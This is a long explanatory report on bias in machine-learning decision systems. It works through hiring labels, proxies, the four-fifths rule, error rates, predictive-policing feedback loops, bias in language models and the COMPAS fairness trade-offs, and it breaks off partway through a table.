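# Bias in machine-learning decision systems: how discriminatory outcomes arise, how they are measured and how serious they are

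## What counts as bias in an automated decision

Algorithmic bias occurs when software that scores, ranks or classifies people systematically disadvantages a group in a way that the purpose of the decision does not justify. Most of this software now uses machine learning, in which a developer gives a program many past cases and the program derives a statistical model for predicting new ones. Employers use such models to screen résumés, score recorded interviews and rank applicants. Police forces use them to suggest suspects from photographs, and public agencies use them to choose people for inspection. A model's output has no effect until a person acts on it or a rule triggers an action, so "decision system" here means the software together with that person or rule.

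### One job application, step by step

Suppose a woman applies to be a warehouse supervisor at a company that screens applicants with a model. The vendor trained the model on data collected some years earlier from the files of several thousand past applicants. Each file carried a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. The vendor chose "was hired" as the label. Choosing "stayed two years" or "got a good rating from the manager" would have produced a different model.

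The model takes her previous jobs, qualifications, dates, address and perhaps the wording of her résumé from her application and calculates a score, say 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. The company has set a threshold of 0.60, so the software marks her "not recommended". A recruiter with four hundred files opens only the recommended ones, so nobody reads hers.

Bias can enter anywhere along this path. If past managers preferred men, the label "was hired" records their preference as though it were merit. A two-year gap for childcare may work as a proxy, a permitted input that carries information about a protected characteristic such as sex or race. The recruiter might have overruled the system in her favour, or might have passed over a woman it recommended. She can't tell from the rejection letter whether the cause was her experience or her sex, which is why nearly all measurement of bias compares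 groups.

### Disparity, bias and unlawful discrimination

A disparity is a measured difference between groups in outcomes or errors, whatever its cause. If a delivery firm requires a driving licence and fewer women than men in the area hold one, the firm's hiring will show a disparity. The job involves driving, so the disparity alone is not bias. The same requirement for a desk job would be biased, because it would exclude more women than men for no reason connected with the work. Equal selection rates don't rule out bias, because a company can select men and women at the same rate while rejecting women who are better qualified than the men it hires.

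Unlawful discrimination is narrower than bias, since it depends on what a particular statute covers. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law on employment discrimination, applies to most private employers with 15 or more employees, according to the *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, a set of official questions and answers from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law. A firm with ten employees can therefore use a badly biased hiring model without breaching Title VII.

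Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of bias should include unfairness. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum counted a system as biased only if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly. They considered discrimination unfair if it denies someone an opportunity or a good on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. Their definition excludes a glitch that loses one application at random, which is unfair to the applicant but not systematic. It also excludes a licence check for drivers, which is systematic but fair. They also sorted biases by origin: preexisting bias comes from society, technical bias from the design, and emergent bias from the way people come to use a finished system.

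*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), begins with the statistical meaning of bias, in which a system is biased when it is systematically inaccurate. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too heavy for everybody is biased in this sense but treats nobody unfairly. Schwartz and colleagues consider this meaning too narrow for the risks of AI and set out three categories. Systemic bias lies in institutional practices that favour some social groups, with or without conscious prejudice. Statistical and computational bias comes from errors such as an unrepresentative sample. Human bias consists of systematic errors in thinking, including those people make when interpreting a model's output.

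A model that perfectly predicts the choices of managers who preferred men is statistically unbiased, because it makes no errors when measured against its label. Friedman and Nissenbaum would call it biased if the managers had no good ground for their preference. Schwartz and colleagues can also classify it as biased, under systemic bias, but they do not require bias to be unfair. They allow that some bias is deliberate and beneficial, as in online shopping recommendations, whereas for Friedman and Nissenbaum a beneficial bias would be close to a contradiction.

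The 1996 sense is more useful for decisions about people, so from here on bias means systematically disadvantaging a group in a way that the decision's stated purpose does not justify. A drawback of this definition is that people have to argue about whether a disadvantage is justified, which no calculation can settle.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic. A model that took sex as an input and gave women lower scores because of it would be a clear example. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule disadvantages one group more than others, as a penalty for career gaps might disadvantage women. Employment guidance calls this adverse impact.

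The Supreme Court read disparate impact into Title VII in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company had required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black applicants and employees. The Court ruled against the company even though lower courts had found no intentional discrimination. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps of a modern claim. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused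 an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

In that opinion, written for the EEOC, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel also argues that the commission has been applying the theory unconstitutionally. The office's main concern is that employers who fear liability for unequal results will start making decisions by race. It cites New Haven, Connecticut, where the fire department had to choose between keeping a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better and throwing out the results because of that racial gap. The office would therefore impose liability only where a disparity supports a strong inference of intentional discrimination, and would presume that selection procedures are job-related.

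According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former leaders of the equal-employment agencies responded that the Supreme Court has repeatedly treated both theories as enforceable without conflict. They also said that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. The Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that the opinion changes neither the statute nor the precedents.

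This matters for machine learning because a model that predicts some outcome at work will nearly always have a plausible connection with the job, and nobody at the company may have intended its results. Under the Justice Department's reading, few such models would expose an employer to liability, however large the disparity. Under *Griggs*, the employer would have to show that the score is related to the work.

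Disability discrimination does not fit neatly into either theory. Claims under the Americans with Disabilities Act often concern "screen out", where an individual loses a job opportunity because a disability lowers a test result. Schwartz and colleagues warn that comparing group results can miss screen out, and that closing the gap between groups will not necessarily prevent it.

### The four-fifths rule

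The usual US threshold for looking into a disparity comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978 and the EEOC (2024) kept in its regulations. A group's selection rate is the number of its applicants who were selected divided by the number who applied. If that rate is less than four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate, agencies generally regard the difference as evidence of adverse impact.

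Take a model that recommends 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.60 and 0.42, and the impact ratio is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70, which is under the line. Chance could still be the explanation, so the next step is a significance test. The usual one divides the gap between the two rates by its standard error, roughly the size of gap that chance alone would tend to produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

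Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the overall selection rate, 102 / 200 = 0.51. The gap is 0.18 and the standard error is about 0.071, so z is about 2.5. The OFCCP's *Employee Selection Procedures*, guidance from the Labor Department office that oversees federal contractors, treats a z of 2.0 or more as significant in pools of at least 30 people. Chance alone produces a z above 2 or below −2 about one time in twenty.

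In a smaller sample, a firm selects 12 of 20 men and 8 of 20 women. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.67, which looks worse than in the previous example, but z is only about 1.3. If two of the men's places had gone to women, the rates would have been equal. The OFCCP would generally not pursue a case based on this ratio without evidence that the disparity was also statistically and practically significant. Federal appeals courts are split on whether a plaintiff must also show practical significance.

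The rule can also miss a real disparity when the numbers are large. The EEOC gives the example of an employer who refuses anyone with an arrest record, where this would disqualify 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of other white people. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so the ratio is about 0.94, which passes the rule. Yet Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be turned away, and the agencies would find adverse impact. The ratio is insensitive wherever most people pass. If the top rate is 96%, another group's rate would have to drop below 77% to fail the rule. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, published in *Management Science*, calculated how often the ratio misleads in samples of different sizes and found that it misses many real cases and flags a substantial share of fair procedures.

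The EEOC also requires comparisons by sex and by race but not by the two combined, on the reasoning that a neutral procedure without impact by sex or by race is unlikely to harm a subgroup. These comparisons can miss large disparities. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants from each of four groups and selects 60 Black men, 40 Black women, 40 white men and 60 white women. The selection rate is 50% for men, for women, for Black applicants and for white applicants, yet the rate for Black women is 0.67 times the rate for Black men.

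The EEOC calls the 0.8 threshold a "rule of thumb", and a ratio below it was not meant to prove discrimination. Under the Guidelines, an employer whose ratio falls below 0.8 must produce evidence of validity, meaning evidence that the procedure measures or predicts something important to the job. The OFCCP applied this requirement to AI tools as to any other test and refused to accept a seller's assurance that a product was "validated". The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) also addressed assessing adverse impact in AI selection tools.

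The Guidelines may not last. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026) reports that the federal personnel office removed references to them from its hiring rules, effective 31 July 2026. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* says the EEOC has sent its proposal to rescind them to the White House for review. Employers and plaintiffs could still calculate the ratio if the Guidelines were rescinded.

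### Error rates

Selection rates leave out whether the system was right. Suppose someone could know which of the 200 applicants in the larger example would have done the job well. The counts might look like this (they are invented, to show the arithmetic):

| | 100 men | 100 women |
|---|---|---|
| Suited to the job, selected | 45 | 32 |
| Suited, rejected | 5 | 18 |
| Unsuited, selected | 15 | 10 |
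| Unsuited, rejected | 35 | 40 |
| Selection rate (selected ÷ everyone) | 60% | 42% |
| Base rate (suited ÷ everyone) | 50% | 50% |
| False negative rate (suited but rejected ÷ all suited) | 10% | 36% |
| False positive rate (unsuited but selected ÷ all unsuited) | 30% | 20% |
| Precision (suited and selected ÷ all selected) | 75% | 76% |

Half of each group is suited to the job, so a difference in base rates cannot explain why the system selects fewer women. The false negative rate, the share of suited candidates who are rejected, is more than three times as high for women as for men. Precision hardly differs, so an employer who checked only how its recruits turned out would see men and women doing about equally well and might conclude that the model was fair. The employer has no record of how well the 18 suited women it rejected would have done the job.

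Which error matters most depends on what the system is used for. A false positive in hiring gets someone a job, but in a face search or a fraud check it makes an innocent person a suspect, so the false positive rate is the first figure to look at in those cases. Precision, the share of flagged people who were flagged correctly, matters there too, because it can be low even when the false positive rate is small if very few people have the trait in question. When base rates differ between groups, making one measure equal across the groups can make another unequal.

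### Racial profiling

Racial profiling means using race, or a stand-in for it, to decide whom to suspect, stop, search or investigate. The UN's Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination addressed it in a general recommendation, CERD (2020). The recommendation recalls the committee's earlier call on states to prevent questioning, arrests and searches that are in reality based solely on a person's appearance or ethnic group, and any profiling that exposes a person to greater suspicion.

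The word "solely" is hard to apply to software, because a risk model may combine thirty inputs and no score rests on one alone. Amnesty International (2021) avoids this problem by defining ethnic profiling as any use of race, nationality or origin by officials, even in combination with other factors, unless they are acting on a description of a suspect. By that definition, using a fraud model that adds points for foreign nationality is profiling, whatever its other inputs, but looking for a white man because a witness described one is not.

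Explicit use of race or nationality is fairly easy to establish for anyone who can get the list of inputs, but use of a proxy is harder to establish. Deleting the race column does not remove proxies such as postcode, which carries much of the same information where neighbourhoods are segregated.

Face recognition software compares images and needs no entry for race. If it still produces more false matches for Black people, it exposes them to greater suspicion. The committee's broader phrase would cover this, even though no official took race into account in Amnesty's sense. "Disparity in false positive rates" is a more exact description, and testers can use it to decide what to measure.

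### What different kinds of evidence can show

Nobody can observe the whole path from training data to rejection, so researchers study parts of it. Mathematical argument can establish which measures of fairness a system can satisfy together, whatever the data, but not how any actual employer behaves. The best way to establish cause is a controlled experiment in which researchers send out or score two applications that differ only in the name. A consistent difference in the response must come from what the name signals. But the researchers pick the jobs and the résumés, which may not match those of real applicants.

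A laboratory test of face recognition runs the software on photographs of people whose identity is known, which gives error rates for each group under stated conditions. Those rates may not hold for other images, such as a blurred still from a shop camera. Records from systems in use cover real people in realistic numbers, but the groups differ in many ways at once, and the records rarely show what would have happened to people the system turned away.

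Studies of recruiters, officers and caseworkers test whether these people correct a system's biased recommendations or follow them. Reported cases, such as a lawsuit or a wrongful arrest, can show how an error came to affect one person and what harm it did, but not how often similar errors affect others.

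## How a trained model comes to discriminate

A model can disadvantage women even if its developers didn't intend it to and gave it no data on sex. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) argued that most algorithmic discrimination is unintended and comes from ordinary decisions about what to predict, which past cases to learn from and which details to collect about each person. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) sorted the causes by the stage at which they enter, including the testing and use of the finished model.

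Distinguishing between the causes of bias matters because a remedy for one may not fix another. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's, and who improves it by adding photographs of women. Her colleague has a model, trained on human ratings, that predicts the suitability of job candidates and rejects too many women. He also adds more data on women, but nothing changes because the new records contain the same kind of flawed ratings.

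The warehouse company will be the example throughout. Suppose its vendor has records of 1,000 men and 1,000 women who have worked as supervisors, and that 200 in each group are able, meaning they do the job well.

### What the label records

Managers recorded 90% of the 200 able men as successes but only 60% of the 200 able women, and they recorded nobody else as a success. The labels therefore give a success rate of 18% for men (180 people) and 12% for women (120), when the true rate is 20% for both. A model that learns these labels perfectly will rate men as 50% more likely than women to succeed. With ten times as many women in the file, the labelled success rate for women would still be 12%.

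Ordinary testing won't reveal the fault either, because the same managers labelled the records that developers hold back for testing. A model that gave men and women equal scores would fit those records slightly worse than the biased one. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), given to the EEOC, uses the example of an employer that has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges. A model trained on those decisions can learn to reject them too.

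A label can also mislead when everyone has filled it in honestly. Suppose the managers judged fairly, but the vendor defined success as "rated well and still here after two years". If 90% of the able men stayed and 60% of the able women did, perhaps because the shifts clash with school hours, 18% of men and 12% of women would again be labelled successful. The numbers alone wouldn't show whether unfair ratings or different rates of staying caused the gap, yet training managers better would help only if the ratings were unfair. If the cause was different rates of staying, whether the model is biased depends on what the company needs. If it wants people who can do the job, it has chosen the wrong label. If it needs people who stay, the label is accurate, and the question becomes whether the shifts have to be arranged that way.

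Suresh and Guttag class both of these faults as measurement bias, in which the recorded label is a poor proxy for what the developer wants to measure. They also include uneven scrutiny. If supervisors watch one group of factory workers more closely, they will find more mistakes in that group. Health-care spending is also a poor proxy for medical need, and a program that used it as one put Black patients at a disadvantage. Suresh and Guttag keep a separate category, historical bias, for data that accurately describe an unequal world. For example, women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, but better measurement can't settle whether 5% of the results in an image search for "CEO" should be women.

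### Too few cases, or the wrong details

Now suppose that the labels are right, at 20% for each group, but the file holds 1,000 men and only 50 women. By chance, the observed success rate could fall between about 17.5% and 22.5% for men, and between about 9% and 31% for women. This error could favour either group. But women are systematically disadvantaged when able women have different backgrounds from able men, because training reduces total error and men make up 95% of the records. Barocas and Selbst describe the same problem with older employees who do a job well but lack the credentials of their more numerous younger colleagues. The model learns to value the younger group's credentials.

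Even a representative sample may not prevent this because, as Suresh and Guttag point out, a group that makes up 5% of the population will supply only 5% of the examples. The same shortage in the test data can hide the resulting errors. Darker-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common collections for testing face analysis, so a program could fail on every one of those women and still be right more than 92% of the time.

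Even when the training data include many correctly labelled women, the recorded information may predict ability better for men. Suppose 160 of the 200 able men hold a logistics certificate but only 80 of the 200 able women do, because more of the women learned on the job. Another 40 of the 800 other people in each group also hold one. Three-quarters of certificate holders are able, compared with fewer than one in ten of the rest, so a model will recommend the holders. It then selects 200 men and 120 women, an impact ratio of 0.60, and misses 20% of the able men and 60% of the able women.

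Barocas and Selbst call this a problem of granularity. Their example is the reputation of an applicant's university, which is a poor guide to job skills. Members of some protected groups are also less likely to have a prestigious university on their résumés. A work sample would identify more of the able women, but it costs money, while the applicant provides the credential for free.

Sometimes the same input means different things in different groups. HbA1c, a blood measure used to diagnose and monitor diabetes, varies in complex ways with ethnicity and sex. A single model fitted to everyone may therefore suit no group well, even if the data includes equal numbers from each group. Suresh and Guttag call this aggregation bias. Removing sex or ethnicity from the inputs would not help.

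### Why deleting sex does not work

Go back to the managers' biased labels, 18% and 12%. The company tells the vendor to remove sex from the file. All that remains is one proxy, which agrees with sex for 90% of people and has nothing to do with ability. The model can now separate people only by what the proxy reads:

| Proxy reads | Men | Women | Recorded successes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
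| "man" | 900 | 100 | 162 + 12 = 174 | 17.4% |
| "woman" | 100 | 900 | 18 + 108 = 126 | 12.6% |

A threshold anywhere between the two scores selects 90% of the men and 10% of the women. It also rejects 100 men whose records resemble a typical woman's. With the column deleted, the system no longer receives sex as an input, but most of the disadvantage remains.

The proxy predicts what managers wrote down but not who is able, since exactly 20% of the people in each row of the table are able. If the company checked whether the proxy was a valid predictor, it would probably still be reassured, because the difference between 17.4% and 12.6% gives a z of about 3.0, well above the usual threshold for significance.

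A single input that matches sex for 90% of people would be fairly easy to spot, but a model can reach the same accuracy by combining weaker inputs. Suppose nine inputs, such as a hobby, a first job or a turn of phrase, each match sex for 70% of people, independently of the others. A majority vote of the nine matches sex for 90%. Real inputs overlap, so the model would need more of them, but a résumé contains far more than nine. The best-known case of a model finding such clues is Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool, which reportedly marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, uses the term "redundant encodings" for this repetition of a protected characteristic across the permitted data.

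Removing every proxy is rarely possible, because many also carry useful information. Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would quit, found that the distance from home to work was one of the best predictors. It dropped the input because distance, like a postcode, can reveal race, but other companies kept using it. Barocas and Selbst know of no obvious test for how strong the link with a protected group must be before an employer should worry, or how useful an input must be to justify keeping it. They also note that an employer could look for proxies on purpose to disguise deliberate discrimination. They consider this the lesser danger, because discrimination is already so hard to prove that few employers would need to disguise it this way.

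Cofone, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, describes the resulting conflict for regulators: avoiding disparate treatment means not considering sex or race, but avoiding disparate impact means considering them. The warehouse company, for example, could not have drawn up the table above without knowing who was a woman.

### What the threshold adds

In the managers' labels, women succeeded at two-thirds the rate of men. The model's average scores are closer, at 16.9% for men and 13.1% for women, because the proxy is wrong for one person in ten. Yet the system selects 90% of men and 10% of women, an impact ratio of 0.11. The threshold produces this gap because it selects everyone above it and rejects everyone below it, however small the difference in their scores. A threshold below 12.6% would have selected everybody, and one above 17.4% would have selected nobody.

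The effect remains even when the inputs are much better. Suppose the vendor adds a flawless test of ability but still trains on the managers' labels. Among the 400 able people, the model now scores those whose proxy reads "man" at 87% and those whose proxy reads "woman" at 63%. Everyone else scores zero. A threshold of 50% selects all the able people, so the disparity disappears. But if the company has only 200 places and fills them from the top of the list, it takes 180 men and 20 women. The model is the same in both cases, so an audit of its scores alone would miss the difference.

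### Feedback

If a company hires the people its model selects and later retrains the model on their records, the model's past decisions shape the data it learns from. In the first version of the example, the new file would contain nine men for every woman and no evidence about the women the company turned away.

Police records are the best-studied case. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but by chance the police have recorded 11 incidents in one and 10 in the other. Each day, a program sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded incidents, and the patrol finds and records one more. After 100 days the totals are 111 and 10. An analyst who relied on these records alone would conclude that the first district had about eleven times as much crime. If the second district had started with 12 incidents, it would have received every patrol instead.

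This result assumes that the patrol always goes to the district with the longer record and always finds something there. It also assumes that only the patrol adds to the records, that old incidents never drop out of them, and that police presence does not discourage crime. If residents of each district also reported one incident a day, the records would contain 211 and 110 incidents after 100 days. The distortion would be much smaller, but every patrol would still go to the first district.

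In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) replaced the fixed rule with one that assigns each patrol at random, with each district's probability proportional to its recorded crime. They modelled this as drawing balls from an urn, with one colour for each district, and adding a ball of a district's colour whenever a patrol finds a crime there. If crime rates are equal, neither district ends up with all the patrols, but the split does not reliably settle at 50 to 50. A district's long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution set by the starting counts. For counts of 11 and 10, the first district's share averages 52% with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so a lasting split of 65 to 35 would not be surprising.

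With unequal crime rates the feedback does run away. Write n for a district's recorded incidents and λ for the chance that a patrol finds a crime there. The probability that the next recorded incident comes from district A is

n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

Each district's record grows in proportion to its own size, but the two grow at different rates. Ensign and colleagues proved that if patrols find crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other, all patrols eventually go to the second. With rates this close, that could take a very long time, because the larger record would have to grow about a hundred-billion-fold for the ratio of the smaller to the larger to fall by a factor of ten. Patrols shifted much faster in their simulations with estimates from Oakland, California, where the gaps between districts were wider and old incidents faded from the record. In those simulations,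 the district that should have received 57% of patrols received practically all of them within 1,000 simulated days.

Reports from residents also weaken this loop, because people can report a crime whether or not police are patrolling nearby. If reports reflect crime accurately and make up half of the data, the district with the 11% rate gets 53.6% of patrols under Ensign and colleagues' formula, only slightly more than its 52.4% share of the crime. But they caution that real reporting varies between areas and types of crime. The danger of a runaway loop is therefore greatest for offences that police mostly discover themselves, such as drug possession.

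In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) simulated the use of PredPol, a commercial program that predicts where crime will occur, on Oakland's drug crime records. PredPol's model comes from the study of earthquakes and treats each recorded crime as likely to set off others nearby. Lum and Isaac compared the program's suggestions with estimates of where drug users live. According to *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where Lum worked, if police find additional crime where the program sends them, it will suggest those places more and more, and even data that was representative at first will become unrepresentative. The FAQ says this feedback does not depend on the estimates of where drug users live. Because the simulation assumed that police would find the additional crime, it shows how the feedback can arise but not how often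 it occurs in actual cities.

Ensign and colleagues also found a way to break the loop in their model without changing the program itself. If police visit one district 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the department discards 90% of the incidents they discover in the first and 10% of those in the second. Districts with equal crime then contribute equally to the data. The correction assumes that patrols are equally likely to record a given crime in either district.

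### How language models acquire associations

Recruiters now also use large language models, which were not trained on any employer's records. In pre-training, such a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Suppose somebody wrote a short profile of each of the 300 successful supervisors in the managers' biased records, 180 of whom are men. A model trained only on those profiles would learn that "he" is the right pronoun 60% of the time. There is no "success" label to correct, because the association is in the text itself.

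In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) traced gender bias from training text to model output, which was possible because the developers of the OLMo models publish their training data. They counted gendered words in sentences that mentioned any of 220 occupations. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones, and homemaker had the highest female share, at 85%. When the pre-trained model wrote about the same occupations, its proportions followed those in the training text, but women appeared slightly less often. Changing the prompts or the way the model picked its words made little difference.

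The associations form early in training. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 copies of models saved at different points in training. They compared the probabilities each copy assigned to paired sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". In a small OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply within the first 7% of pre-training, while the model was still learning basic language skills. The preference tended to be stronger when the words in a stereotype appeared together more often in the training text.

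Yahia and colleagues found no simple way to filter the training text that would prevent bias. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to neutral on both tests, but it moved the race scores in opposite directions. Retraining with a different random starting point changed the overall score by at most 4 percentage points, but it changed the score for stereotypes about physical appearance by 19 points.

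### What later training changes

After pre-training, developers train a model further on example answers and on judgments about which of two answers is better. This post-training is meant to make the model helpful and discourage offensive output. How much it reduces bias depends on what researchers measure.

Yahia and colleagues found that post-training shifted the models' preferences on the sentence pairs only slightly, and in different directions for different models. When they copied internal signals from a pre-trained model into its post-trained version, or the reverse, the copied signals had nearly the same effect on the stereotyped preference as the model's own. They tested no model above 13 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about cognitive biases,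 which are errors of reasoning and not prejudices about groups. Models kept the biases of their own pre-training even when the researchers swapped the data used for later training.

Post-training can also hide an association. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared a pre-trained Llama 3 model with its post-trained version. When asked directly, the pre-trained model endorsed statements linking "black" with guilt, weapons or negative traits 49.6% of the time, and the post-trained model 8.1%. But when the models had to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet", the share of biased pairings was 64.1% before post-training and 91.4% after it. Sun and colleagues traced this to the post-trained model representing the two words as colours, which presumably did not trigger what it had learned about avoiding racism. In a smaller version of the model, replacing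 the internal signals for the two words with signals from a sentence plainly about race reduced biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%.

The finding is less alarming for hiring than it sounds. Résumés contain names, and when names that suggest race replaced the colour words, the biased pairings fell to 38.5%, below the 50% expected from random pairing. The high figure for the colour words may also partly reflect the ordinary symbolism of black and white, since it was just as high when the prompt stated that they were colours.

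In decisions about applicants, post-training can reverse the direction of the bias. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one of its thirteen models to favour men significantly, while most of the later models favoured women. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) hypothesises that safety training overcorrects, but testing this would require comparing the same model before and after post-training. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) made that comparison and found that post-training increased both the models' preference for women and Black applicants and their penalty for disabled applicants.

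Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the safety examples used to train OLMo 3. Disability came up in nearly as many examples (4.6%) as race (5.1%) or gender (5.8%). But examples arguing for a group's equal standing were 40% rarer for disability than for race, and 34% rarer than for gender. This fits the pattern in the decisions, but a comparison of three groups in one model's data can't establish that the examples caused it.

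Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked successive versions of an OLMo 3 model for stories about workers whose sex the prompt didn't specify. After the first, second and third stages of post-training, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31, 2.77 and 3.14 times those for the pre-trained model. For an occupation that started at an even split, the last figure would mean women in 76% of the stories. Stereotypes remained, with secretaries still far more likely to be women than carpenters were. Word counts don't explain the shift toward women. In the example answers used for the first stage, female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the selected occupations referred to men.

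Bias can also come from the judgments about which answers are better or worse. Developers often use these judgments to train a reward model, a second model that grades answers during post-training. The judgments are labels, so they can carry prejudice just as the warehouse managers' records did. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) trained standard reward models on judgments with a known gender bias, and the reward models largely reproduced it. Models trained with rewards from separately scored criteria showed much less of this bias, because such criteria restrict what a reward model can pick up from the people or models doing the judging.

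## Why measures of fairness conflict

Correcting a biased model requires deciding what counts as fair, and a model that is fair by one common measure is often unfair by another. Researchers studying educational and employment tests encountered this problem in the 1960s and 1970s, as Matsui Smola and Smola recount in *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026). The problem became a public dispute in 2016, over a program US courts used to predict reoffending.

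### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS, a product of the company Northpointe, gave defendants a risk score from 1 to 10. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014. The county used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters matched the scores to later criminal records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and any score of 5 or more as a prediction of it. These were the results for Black and white defendants:

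| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Criminal history explains only part of this gap. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) calculated that the odds of such a score in this group were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

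Northpointe replied that its ratings were about equally reliable for both races because their precision was similar. Other researchers defended COMPAS with a closely related test, calibration. A score is calibrated if people who receive it reoffend at the same rate whatever their group, so a judge can interpret it without adjusting for race. ProPublica answered that Northpointe was looking at COMPAS from the point of view of its customers, mainly judges, and that it looked very different to defendants wrongly classified as future criminals.

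*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how ProPublica's reporters assembled their records had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affects precision but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that the two sides' figures are linked. Write p for a group's base rate, PPV for precision (short for positive predictive value), and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. In a group of N people, Np reoffend, and the system flags Np(1 − FNR) of them. For each person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the N(1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives the rate:

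FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

A hypothetical system assesses two groups of 1,000 defendants, with a precision of 70% and a false negative rate of 30% in both. The base rate of reoffending is 50% in group A and 30% in group B. In group A, 500 people reoffend and the system flags 350 of them. Those 350 are 70% of everyone it flags, so it also flags 150 of the 500 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 30%. In group B, it flags 210 of the 300 who reoffend and 90 of the 700 who do not, a false positive rate of 13%.

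If the court jailed flagged defendants for a year and released everyone else, people in group A who would not have reoffended would spend an average of 3.6 months in jail, compared with 1.5 months for such people in group B.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a related theorem about scores. No score can meet all three of the following conditions unless the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who reoffend, and the same average score in both groups for people who do not.

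The proof starts from the fact that a calibrated score must average p across a group with base rate p. If x is the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average of those who do, then (1 − p)x + py = p. For group A this is 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5, and for group B it is 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3. If x and y are the same in both groups, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so everyone who reoffends scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. The proof does not depend on software, so it applies equally to a judge's own estimates.

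Equal selection rates also conflict with equal error rates. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) showed that a system can have both only if base rates are equal or its decisions are no better than random. If the same numbers described hiring, with "suited to the job" in place of "reoffends", the tool would select 50% of group A and 30% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.60. It would fail the four-fifths rule even though it was equally precise for both groups and missed the same share of suited people in each.

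### What each position would require

To compare the proposed solutions, suppose that the flags come from a calibrated score with three possible values, and that the court detains everyone above a threshold of 50%:

| Risk score | People in group A | People in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 500 | 300 |
| 30% | 500 | 100 |
| 10% | 0 | 600 |

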